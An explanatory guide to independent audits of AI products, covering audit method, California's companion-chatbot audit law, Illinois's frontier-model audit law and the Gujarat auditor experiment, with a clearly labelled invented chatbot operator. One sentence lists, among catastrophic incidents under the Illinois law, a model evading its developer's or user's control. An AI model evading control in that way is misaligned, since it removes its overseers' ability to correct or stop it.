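# Independent audits of AI products: access to internal records and corrective plans

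## What an independent audit of an AI product is

In an independent audit of an AI product, an outside auditor examines whether the product and the controls around it meet stated requirements. The operator is the company that offers the product to users and undergoes the audit. The auditor is a person or firm with no financial stake in the operator or in the result. The auditor works from the operator's own records, staff and systems, which distinguishes an audit from a product review or a test that anyone with an account could run.

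Independent auditing comes from older fields, especially finance, where outside accountants read confidential books and publish conclusions that people outside the company can rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes something similar for the companies that build the most capable AI models. In the paper's terms, an audit can combine evaluation and verification. Evaluation measures a property, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's statement that it tested a model before release.

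The word "audit" is used loosely, though. Under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Audit*, auditors need only have no responsibility for what they examine, so a company's own staff can qualify. The word is used even more loosely in AI. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that look at whole AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that their criteria varied widely. More than 66 per cent were only concepts or proposals. Readers of a document called an audit therefore have to check who did the work and what they saw.

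The worked examples use an invented operator with invented figures. It runs one chatbot, whose 100,000 teenage users hold one million conversations a month, about ten each. The chatbot stores a memory of each user across sessions (continuous periods of use), so a remark from March can shape a reply in June. The operator ships one update a month. A yearly audit would have to cover twelve million conversations and about a dozen versions of the product. A failure that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would happen 100 times a month.

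### From criteria to recheck

An audit starts with criteria, then proceeds to evidence, findings, a conclusion, corrections, and a recheck. The chapters of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a general handbook for auditors, follow much the same order.

Audit criteria are the written requirements that the auditor compares its findings against. They may come from a statute such as California's Adam's Law, from a contract or from the operator's own policies. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) governs the yearly audits of very large online platforms and search engines under the EU's Digital Services Act. Under it, the auditor bases the criteria on the benchmarks that the company itself uses to monitor compliance, so a company with a lenient benchmark can pass. The Commission's mild remedy is that an auditor who finds the company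 compliant by its own benchmark, but has remarks about the benchmark, records a conclusion of "positive with comments".

Suppose the criterion for the invented operator is that when a user writes of wanting to die, the chatbot's next reply gives a crisis-line number and a trained reviewer reads the conversation within 24 hours. The auditor needs evidence, which the Commission defines broadly to include documents, databases, interviews and the auditor's own tests. The auditor takes 400 flagged conversations from the conversation log, which stores real users' exchanges with the product, and checks when a reviewer opened each one. It also interviews the reviewers and sends test messages to the chatbot.

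A finding is a documented gap between the criteria and the evidence. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training text for performance auditors, divides a finding into the criterion, the condition (the situation that exists), the cause and the effect. In the invented case, the condition is that 52 of the 400 conversations, or 13 per cent, waited more than 24 hours for review. The cause is that no reviewers work at weekends. The effect is that some teenagers who wrote on a Friday night about wanting to die had no human reader until Monday.

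The auditor must then judge whether this is a material deviation, a gap large enough to change what a reader would conclude about compliance or safety. The Commission considers deviations both individually and together, so several small gaps can add up to a material one. A deviation can be material even if it has harmed no one. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for audits of US listed companies, treats financial controls the same way. Under its *AS 2201*, the severity of a deficiency depends on how likely the control is to fail and how large the resulting error could be, whether or not an error has occurred.

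Under the EU rules, an auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each obligation. The weekend gap would get a "negative". An auditor who could not see enough evidence to reach a conclusion has to say so. If the company has restricted the auditor's work, the PCAOB requires the auditor to disclaim an opinion or withdraw from the engagement.

Correction starts with a corrective plan, a written list of repairs for the findings. Each repair has an owner, a deadline and a test that shows it is done. Here the head of user safety might have to staff a weekend shift by 1 March, and the test might be that reviewers open 99 per cent of flagged conversations on time for six weekends in a row. The auditor then draws a fresh sample to check whether the delays have stopped, because a rota with names on it shows only that the operator hired people.

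### Benchmarks, red teams, internal audits, certificates and monitors

Several other kinds of examination are called audits or used in place of one. A benchmark test puts a fixed set of questions to a model and scores the answers. An auditor can use the results as evidence, but with some caution. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement of draft guidance from the US standards institute, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) also reports that scores obtained through the programming interface for developers are a poor guide to the chatbot that ordinary people use. The invented operator's product combines a model with a memory, filters and standing instructions, and a score for the model alone covers none of those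 additions.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, defines red teaming as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities. A red team that coaxes the chatbot into describing methods of self-harm has shown that the failure is possible, but not how often teenagers encounter it without provoking it. NIST (2025) therefore treated model testing, red teaming and field testing as distinct sources of data in a pilot evaluation that combined them. An auditor may use all three but must still compare the results with a written requirement.

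An internal audit more closely resembles an independent one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a unit that examines a company's governance, risk management and controls and reports directly to the board. Its advantage is access, which in principle is unlimited and can continue all year. Its weakness is credibility. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, partly because the results are seldom shared outside the company. An internal audit still serves the company even if an outside firm runs it. An independent auditor may use internal audit work, within limits. For example, the PCAOB tells auditors of financial controls not to use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are.

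A certificate attests that a company or system met a particular standard. It may well rest on a third-party audit, so its scope needs checking. AI developers commonly display ISO security certificates and SOC 2 reports, which cover a service provider's data controls. Gomez and colleagues say these support separate technical claims, but found little evidence that such assurance extends to company-wide governance. The hypothetical operator could hold a valid certificate for the security of its conversation logs even if the conversations themselves caused harm.

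A monitor is an outsider appointed under a court order or settlement to check compliance over several years. The order or settlement sets the criteria, and the operator cannot end the monitoring by declining to renew a contract. An audit usually covers a period that has already ended, while a monitor stays on to check whether the promised changes last.

### Whether a control is well designed and whether it works

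An internal control is a procedure or technical measure the operator uses to keep its product within the requirements. A control can fail in its design or in its operation, and financial auditors test for each separately. Under the PCAOB standard, a control is effective in design if it would achieve its purpose when competent people with the proper authority operate it as prescribed. It is effective in operation if such people actually operate it that way.

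The missing weekend shift is a failure of operation. A failure of design would be a detector that evaluates each message separately when flagging conversations. A teenager could grow more hopeless over five sessions without writing any single message that triggers the detector, and no reviewer would see those conversations. The records would look perfect because every flag got a prompt response. An auditor who samples only flagged conversations will miss this failure, because the evidence is in the conversations the detector didn't flag.

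The strength of the evidence depends on how the auditor got it. The PCAOB ranks four methods from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the control independently. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Here, repeating the control would mean taking a set of raw conversations, deciding independently which ones needed a reviewer, and comparing that list with the operator's flags. Under the standard, a control can count as effective without working every time.

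Accountants broadly agree on what a correct set of accounts looks like, so they can say what a control over the accounts has to achieve. That agreement does not carry over well to AI products. For example, how early a chatbot should recognise a teenager's despair is as much a clinical question as a technical one, and if the audit criteria don't cover it, the auditor has to make and defend its own judgement.

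### Whether the operator followed procedures and whether the product is safe

A procedural audit checks whether the operator did what the rules required, such as writing the risk assessment, training the reviewers and running the test before release. A substantive audit checks whether the product is safe in the respect the rules address. Terminology varies. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes process audits from technology-oriented audits, uses "audit" alone for the latter, and calls the combination "assurance".

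The European Commission distinguishes obligations of means, which are procedural, from obligations of results, which the company must achieve, and wants auditors to choose their methods accordingly. It also requires them to look beyond paperwork. On the protection of minors, auditors should ask whether the company has tools for establishing users' ages, whether the tools are effective, and how the company itself checks that they are. For chat functions built on language models, auditors should first assess the company's controls, then choose tests based on how strong those controls are. Where the controls are weak or the evidence about them is inconclusive, auditors should combine methods, such as studying system logs and testing in a simulated environment.

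Procedural checks are cheap, two auditors will usually agree on the answer, and an operator finds it hard to argue about whether a document exists. But they can crowd out everything else. Brundage and colleagues list a procedural focus that can miss systemic problems among the failings of financial auditing, and they worry that AI audits could become a checkbox exercise. The invented operator could produce a signed risk assessment for each of its twelve updates and still run a chatbot that encourages a lonely fifteen-year-old to keep secrets from her parents.

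Testing the product alone is also insufficient, because a chatbot that passes in June may fail after the July update, and whether anyone at the company would notice depends on its procedures. An audit of a product that changes every month needs to test the product and examine the company's procedures, and its report has to make clear which of the two each conclusion rests on.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

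An audit's assurance level is how much confidence its conclusion deserves, given the time, access and evidence behind it. Accountants work with two levels, which the international standard ISAE 3000 defines for examinations of anything other than past financial statements. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the practitioner in a reasonable assurance engagement reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. A limited assurance engagement involves less work and leaves a greater risk, but it must still raise readers' confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential".

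The wording of an audit's conclusion shows which level of assurance the auditor is giving. ICAEW's *limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the English chartered accountants' institute, gives model wording for both. Reasonable assurance is worded positively, as the auditor's opinion that the company's statement is fair. Limited assurance is worded negatively, as a report that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate that the statement is materially wrong. A hurried reader can easily mistake one for the other. Suppose reviewers never opened 2 per cent of the invented operator's flagged conversations. A random sample of 40 flagged conversations would miss all the unopened ones about 45 per cent of the time, and the auditor could truthfully report that nothing had come to its attention. With a sample of 400, the chance of missing them all falls to about three in 10,000.

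The EU's platform audits require reasonable assurance, which the European Commission describes as high but short of certainty. Limited assurance covers such a wide range of effort that ICAEW advises practitioners to describe in plain English what they did. It also warns against comparing limited assurance with the half-yearly reviews of listed companies' accounts, which can rely on questions and trend analysis because the auditor already knows the company's books and has recently tested its controls. The auditor has much less to rely on with a newer subject, such as a carbon footprint that one employee worked out on a spreadsheet. Most chatbot safety figures are surely closer to the carbon footprint example. For AI developers, Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which rise with the auditor's access.

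### What testing from outside cannot settle

Outsiders have made important findings without anyone's permission. Verma and colleagues cite an audit by the news organisation ProPublica, which revealed bias against defendants of colour in COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Researchers can also talk to a chatbot and publish its replies.

Outside testers face practical limits. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* limited its tests to 150 queries every three hours to spare the live services, and it cautions that terms of service may forbid automated testing. At that pace a team could send at most 36,000 messages in a 30-day month, compared with the hypothetical operator's million conversations. The team's test accounts would also lack the months of stored memory that shape the replies a real teenager gets.

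*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI tools, argues that a failure rate measured from outputs is a lower bound on the true rate, since some failures aren't visible in the outputs. This bound applies only to the cases tested. If the testers picked unusually hard cases, the measured rate may still be higher than the one ordinary users experience.

More testing would ease some of these problems, but it would not reveal what the company knew, measured and decided, because the product's replies don't contain those facts. The invented operator's staff might have noticed the weekend delays in April and seen on a dashboard that they had doubled by June, and a manager might still have put off the hiring until the next budget. The chatbot would answer a test message the same way if nobody had noticed the delays. To tell negligence from ignorance, an auditor needs to see the dashboard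 and the meeting minutes and talk to the staff. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined part of the platform's source code and still listed questions that its researchers could not resolve without the company's engineers and undisclosed settings.

Before the audit begins, the European Commission's rules require the company to give the auditor a description of its controls with all present and past measurements, any analysis it has made of its own risks, and an account of who makes which decisions. During the audit, the company must give the auditor access to its systems, test environments, premises and staff.

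Inside access can lead to what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which readers take a correct result about one part of a company for a result about the whole. For example, the invented operator might give the auditor a test copy of the chatbot with the memory switched off, and every measurement on that copy could be accurate but irrelevant. Outside observers offer some protection against this. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), no single party sees everything, since internal teams have the deepest technical access while users and external researchers often encounter behaviour that controlled tests never produce. A parent's complaint about something the chatbot remembered would be reason enough for the auditor to ask for the version with the memory on.

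## Establishing what the law requires the audit to cover

An auditor first has to work out which law applies, because the law determines what the audit covers and who reads the report. For chatbots that children use, the law to start with is California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. The bill-tracking service GovBuddy reproduces the official text in *SB 1119* (2026).

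That text contains two versions of section 21814, the audit section, and only one can come into force. The shorter version applies if AB 1405, a separate bill that creates a state register of AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026, and most California bills take effect on the following 1 January, so the shorter version should apply. This is worth confirming before any work starts, because the two versions require different reports. For example, the official digest at the top of the Act mentions a lead auditor's signature under penalty of perjury, but only the longer version requires one.

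### Which operators need an audit, and when

Adam's Law applies to companion chatbots. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for legislators, the law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that responds in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across many interactions. The definition excludes customer-service bots, some video-game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. The trade association TechNet objected that it covers general-purpose AI systems, including the assistant a 17-year-old uses for school work.

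The law requires an audit only if the operator lets under-18s use the chatbot. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, announced a ban on under-18s in October 2025 after several lawsuits over harm to young users. A company with such a ban must still determine its users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. But it doesn't need an audit, so no outsider has to check whether the ban keeps children out.

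Until 2032, the Act also exempts operators from the audit if their gross revenue in the previous calendar year was less than $500 million. The invented operator would probably qualify, since reaching $500 million from its 100,000 teenage users alone would mean earning $5,000 a year from each of them. It would still have to meet the Act's other requirements. Suppose, though, that adult customers bring its revenue above the threshold.

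A chatbot already on the market at that point needs its first audit by 1 January 2029, and one that launches later needs an audit before launch. The operator must then get another audit every two years, and also before any substantial modification that its risk assessment shows would increase the risk to children. One audit can cover a set of comparable chatbots, and an operator can reuse an audit done for another law if the scope is substantially similar. The Act gives no grace period to a company that outgrows the exemption after the 2029 deadline, so such a company would be wise to commission an audit before its revenue reaches the threshold.

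### The requirements the auditor has to check

The Act defines a child safety audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes and systems "necessary for compliance with this chapter". The audit criteria are therefore the requirements of the whole chapter, most of which take effect on 1 July 2027. An operator that leaves its first audit until the deadline will have eighteen months of records to show.

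Some of the requirements are easy to test. By default, a child can use the chatbot for at most one hour per continuous session and two hours a day, and push notifications are off. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. An auditor can search the usage records for sessions longer than an hour and check whether a parent had changed the limit for each one.

The invented operator would have to change its product, because its chatbot remembers every user and the Act requires operators to turn off "persistent conversational memory" for children unless a parent turns it on. The rule for users aged 16 and 17 is looser and not well drafted. It appears to allow memory by default if the operator has effective controls, such as limits on long conversations, against the gradual weakening of its safety measures. The auditor would then have to decide whether those controls are effective,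 which is much harder than checking a setting.

Auditors need even more judgement to assess the chatbot's behaviour. The operator must take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of conduct towards children. Some are fairly clear, such as claiming to be human, expressing romantic interest or encouraging a child to hide their use of the chatbot. Others are harder to judge, such as encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support or using praise that is "disproportionate to the context". Two competent auditors could read the same conversation and disagree about whether the praise was disproportionate. One bad reply doesn't prove a violation, because the operator has to take reasonable measures, not prevent every failure.

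The Act also requires a documented crisis response protocol, with a timely and clear referral to a crisis service. If the operator determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent, where that is safe, or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. The requirement that a trained reviewer read the conversation within 24 hours was the invented operator's own rule, not the Act's, and the operator broke it at weekends. The delay would still belong in the audit report, which has to describe whether the operator "adhered to" its policies and practices for complying with the Act. It is arguable whether the delay is also a material deviation from the Act. If the operator relies on its reviewers to recognise imminent threats, it can't act on one until somebody reads the message. Unfortunately, an operator could avoid such a finding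 by promising less in its protocol.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must document a risk assessment. The assessment covers four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each harm, and an operator that used only public benchmarks must justify that choice. The word "any" weakens the requirement, because an operator that did little evaluation would have little to summarise. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in July was stricter, requiring the assessment to consider the likelihood of harm, differences between age groups and data from actual use.

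The July version would have made auditing harder in one respect, because it put children's accounts into an "ephemeral mode" by default, with the operator permanently deleting conversations within 48 hours. An auditor who arrived in December would have found almost nothing from the rest of the year. The enacted text restricts how the chatbot uses old conversations but does not require the operator to delete them. It also requires the operator to keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. This duty begins once the operator has notified a parent of an imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the chatbot. An auditor could use those records to see how the operator handled the worst cases it knew about, but not how often it missed one.

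Finally, the chapter bars the operator from selling children's personal information or using what they say about themselves to target advertising at them. It also bars the operator from designing the safety settings in a way that undermines a user's choices.

### What the report has to contain

Under the shorter version of section 21814, the auditor describes the operator's policies for meeting each requirement, the mitigations it adopted and the tests it ran to see whether they work. The auditor also describes the controls over child-protection features, advertising and data. The report must explain any material deviations and assess the operator's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of them have real authority.

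The longer version adds the names of the audit staff, their conflicts of interest, the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. Leaving these out of an audit report would be a serious omission. According to CIO Dive, a trade publication, the AB 1405 register has its own standards for independence, transparency and integrity, which may partly make up for the omission, but an auditor should describe its methods regardless.

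Much of the required content is descriptive, and the Act doesn't expressly require the auditor to test the chatbot. An auditor could arguably satisfy the reporting clause by documenting the operator's own tests. The Act also sets no assurance level, so the audit contract needs to specify one, along with any independent testing.

The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*, a ballot measure that OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed earlier in 2026, was more specific about testing. It would have required California's attorney general to write rules requiring auditors to test the product's actual outputs through controlled test accounts. But it also provided that auditors "shall not require access to" children's real conversations for testing, so they might have seen only how the chatbot treated simulated teenagers.

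### Who sees the findings

The operator must write a summary of the findings in each required area, including any material deviations, and send it to the attorney general within 30 business days of receiving the report. A responsible officer attests that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The operator must also write a high-level summary and post it on its website within 90 days of receiving the report. If the invented operator received its report on 1 December 2028, the summary for the attorney general would be due in mid-January and the public one by 1 March.

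The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", which the Act does not define. The operator then has another 30 business days to hand it over and can redact trade secrets and private information if it gives a basis for withholding them. The report remains confidential, but the attorney general can use it for enforcement.

This arrangement is weak because the attorney general's main source on whether there is cause to request the report is a summary written by the company that the auditor may have criticised. An operator could mention the weekend delays in one mild sentence and leave out the 13 per cent. The attorney general will have other sources, including a public complaints system that the Act requires by 1 January 2028. The operator must also keep an unredacted copy of the report while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterwards, so a misleading summary could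 come to light much later.

### No duty to adopt a corrective plan

The enacted text does not require the operator to adopt a corrective plan or the auditor to recommend repairs. It also sets no deadline for fixing a material deviation or having someone recheck it. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires platforms to respond to their auditors' recommendations. The hypothetical operator could send its summary on time, leave the weekend shift unstaffed and release about two dozen updates before the next regular audit.

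But the operator would be taking a legal risk. It must comply with the Act whether or not an auditor has found a problem, and it must reasonably mitigate any child safety risk that its risk assessment identifies. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If 60,000 of the invented operator's users were under 16 and it negligently left memory on for all of them without a parent's permission, the maximum would be $300 million. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the operator to stop the violation.

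Audit findings could make these penalties more likely, because an operator that read about a violation in its audit report and did nothing would find it hard to argue later that the violation was merely negligent. But a prosecutor would have to learn about the finding. Children who suffer actual harm, and parents acting for them, can sue over failures in the crisis protocol, default settings and other protections, but not over a missing audit. Because the penalties are calculated per affected child, it isn't clear how a court would set one for an audit that never took place.

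### How the bill changed

Earlier versions would have given the state a much larger role. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the March 2026 version, under which the attorney general would have written rules on who could audit, how auditors should assess compliance and what their reports should contain. Audits would have been annual, starting within 180 days of those rules. Operators would have sent the reports to the attorney general, who could have shared them with prosecutors and, in confidence, with researchers. The attorney general would also have published an annual review with a high-level summary of each audit.

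These features were still in the version of SB 1119 that the Assembly committee considered on 1 July, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) describes the same scheme in a parallel Assembly bill. AB 2023 went no further. LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) shows that it moved to the inactive file on 30 August at the request of SB 1119's author, Senator Steve Padilla. The Senate gave SB 1119 its final approval the next day, by 39 votes to none. By then, the bill no longer included the attorney general's rules, the automatic delivery of reports, the researchers' access or the annual review.

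Business groups had objected to most of these features. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter on behalf of five associations, warned that sharing reports with researchers would expose sensitive information. It also cited the EU's platform audits, where companies had spent "millions of dollars" and found that each audit led straight into the next. TechNet opposed sending any reports to the attorney general and argued that outside audits don't necessarily make products safer than strong internal evaluation does. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, said the costs would fall disproportionately on its members.

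Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that wanted a stronger bill overall, also recommended the two-year cycle. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) projected "significant" one-time costs for the state from the attorney general's rules and "major" annual costs from the public report. The enacted version avoids both costs, although that doesn't prove that they were the reason for the change.

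The Chamber's best argument was that audits need clear standards, and academics who have spent their careers on the effects of technology still disagree about what it does to children. An auditing firm can't settle that question by inspecting a company's files. This is a good reason to be careful about audit conclusions on emotional harm, but a weaker objection to checking whether the one-hour limit works or whether anyone reads crisis messages at weekends. The Chamber also wanted the legislature, rather than the attorney general, to define the role of audits. The final Act removed the attorney general's rules but left much of the methodology open, so auditors may have less guidance than under the earlier bill.

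Supporters saw audits as one part of a larger system of accountability. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy listed them alongside incident reports, auditing standards and the right to sue. In a separate letter to AI companies, 42 state attorneys general called for independent audits that state and federal regulators could review. In their letters in the Assembly analysis, supporters wrote much more about the harm chatbots can do than about how an audit would prevent it. That is understandable, since the harm includes the deaths of teenagers, but it left the industry's claim that audits don't improve safety largely unanswered, though the Chamber offered no measurements to support that claim either.

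On audits, the enacted law requires less than the ballot measure that OpenAI had co-sponsored, which would have required annual audits and delivery of the full reports to the attorney general. *A Victory for Children*, a press release on the bill's passage from its co-author Senator Steve Padilla, described the bill as the most comprehensive protection in the country for children who use chatbots, which may well be true of its restrictions on the product. The ballot measure was narrower in other ways, with a definition of severe harm that covered only significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Critics also objected to a company helping to write its own regulations, and the sponsors had paused the effort by April, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026).

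### Illinois audits developers for catastrophic risk

Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law to impose safety obligations on large AI developers, after California's and New York's, and the first to require an annual independent audit. A developer's audits begin in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

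The law is aimed at catastrophic risk, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill, lists the kinds of incident: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes committed by an AI system without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's or user's control. A teenager's suicide encouraged by a chatbot would not meet this definition. Even a series of such deaths probably wouldn't, because they would not arise from a single incident.

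The audit applies to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and that train "frontier" models, meaning models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Illinois counts affiliates' revenue towards that total. The California exemption doesn't mention affiliates, so a large group might argue that the small subsidiary running its chatbot is exempt.

Much of the Illinois audit checks whether the developer has followed its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law requires it to publish and follow. The statute lists the topics the framework has to cover but leaves most of the substance to the company. A developer could set a high threshold for what it treats as dangerous, stay below it and pass. Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act have a similar weakness when a platform sets itself lenient benchmarks.

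Illinois requires developers to publish more about the audit than California does. According to the law firm Cooley, developers must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, along with a summary of the findings. Readers can then compare the company's summary with at least part of the auditor's text. The report must also assess whether the developer has substantially complied and, where appropriate, recommend improvements. Neither the audit clause in the earlier bill nor Cooley's summary of the enacted law includes a duty to carry out those recommendations.

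The penalties are modest for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, $3 million is 0.6 per cent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Bad publicity may be the stronger incentive, but it could also make companies cautious about what they write down. Cooley warns developers that audit reports can become "roadmaps for regulators" and recommends reviewing the role of legal privilege in the audit process.

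A company that trains a frontier model and also offers it to teenagers as a companion could need both the Illinois and the California audits. The two cover such different risks that one could not easily replace the other. The SAFE KIDS Act is still a proposal in the US Congress, so it does not yet set binding audit criteria.

### Audits under settlements and voluntary promises

An audit can also be one of several ways to comply. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI product summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing. The settlement required the company to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them whenever it advertises them. Alternatively,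 it could hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings.

Disclosure is likely to be cheaper. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of severe errors is below one in 100,000, an auditor would need to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. Disclosure lets customers see how the company arrived at its number, but they still have to take the company's word for the underlying data.

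Some companies promise outside reviews without being legally ordered to. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, committed the company to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. Because a company writes such a promise itself and can usually change it, an auditor relying on one should record the version in force during the audit period. Otherwise, the company could loosen a commitment in November and have its conduct from June judged against the looser version. From 2028, the Illinois law will require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which will give some of these promises more force.

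### The audit requirements compared

| Law or proposal | Who needs an audit | Audit criteria | How often | Who sees the report | Is correction compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1119, as enacted | Operators of companion chatbots that admit under-18s, with an exemption below $500 million in revenue until 2032 | The Act's child-safety requirements | By 1 January 2029 or before a later launch, then every two years, and before riskier updates | The attorney general gets a summary, and the full report only for cause. The public gets a high-level summary. | No corrective plan required, but violations can bring penalties and court orders |
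| California SB 1119, as of 1 July 2026 (superseded) | Operators of companion chatbots | The bill's child-safety requirements, under the attorney general's audit rules | Every year | The attorney general, who could share it with agencies, prosecutors and, in confidence, researchers | No corrective plan in the committee's summary |
| *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (halted) | Providers of conversational AI systems available to children | The measure's child-safety requirements | Every year | The attorney general, who could share details with agencies, researchers and child-safety groups. The public would get a high-level summary. | No, although the auditor would make recommendations |
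| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier model developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates | The developer's published safety framework and the Act's transparency rules | Every year from 2028 | The public gets a redacted report and a summary. The state also receives the report. | No duty to follow the auditor's recommendations in the audit clause, but violations can bring penalties |

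## Choosing an auditor who is independent and competent

Under Adam's Law, the operator chooses its own auditor and pays it. Most audits, including those of company accounts, work this way, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client, and a reputation for leniency may attract new ones. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to find out what happens under a different arrangement.

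### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. An auditor visits the plant three times, measures its air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. Under the original rules, the regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

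The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, in which each plant had to accept an auditor the researchers had picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

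Auditors under the old system often reported false readings. For airborne particles, they reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit, with 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. Back-checks at the same plants found only 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. Some false reporting continued, since 39 per cent of their particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement probably did not come from better auditors joining the new system.

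About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The reductions came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limits.

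They tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee.

### How far the result carries over to AI

The sample was too small to test each change separately, so nobody knows how much random assignment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect a higher fee and do no more work. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. This evidence is weaker, though, because all the auditors in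 the new system became eligible at once. A government that copied only one part of the package shouldn't expect the same result.

The conflict of interest is much the same in AI, but the measurements are often less clear-cut. A second team with the same instruments should get roughly the same particle reading. Some chatbot evidence can be checked in the same way. An auditor can compare two timestamps to see whether a reviewer opened a flagged conversation within 24 hours, and a back-check would be even easier than in Gujarat because a stored record doesn't change between visits. But honest teams can disagree on questions of judgement, such as whether a chatbot's praise was excessive. A bonus for matching the second team would then reward auditors for guessing its opinions. It would be better to limit any accuracy bonus to factual checks and record disagreements about judgement in the report.

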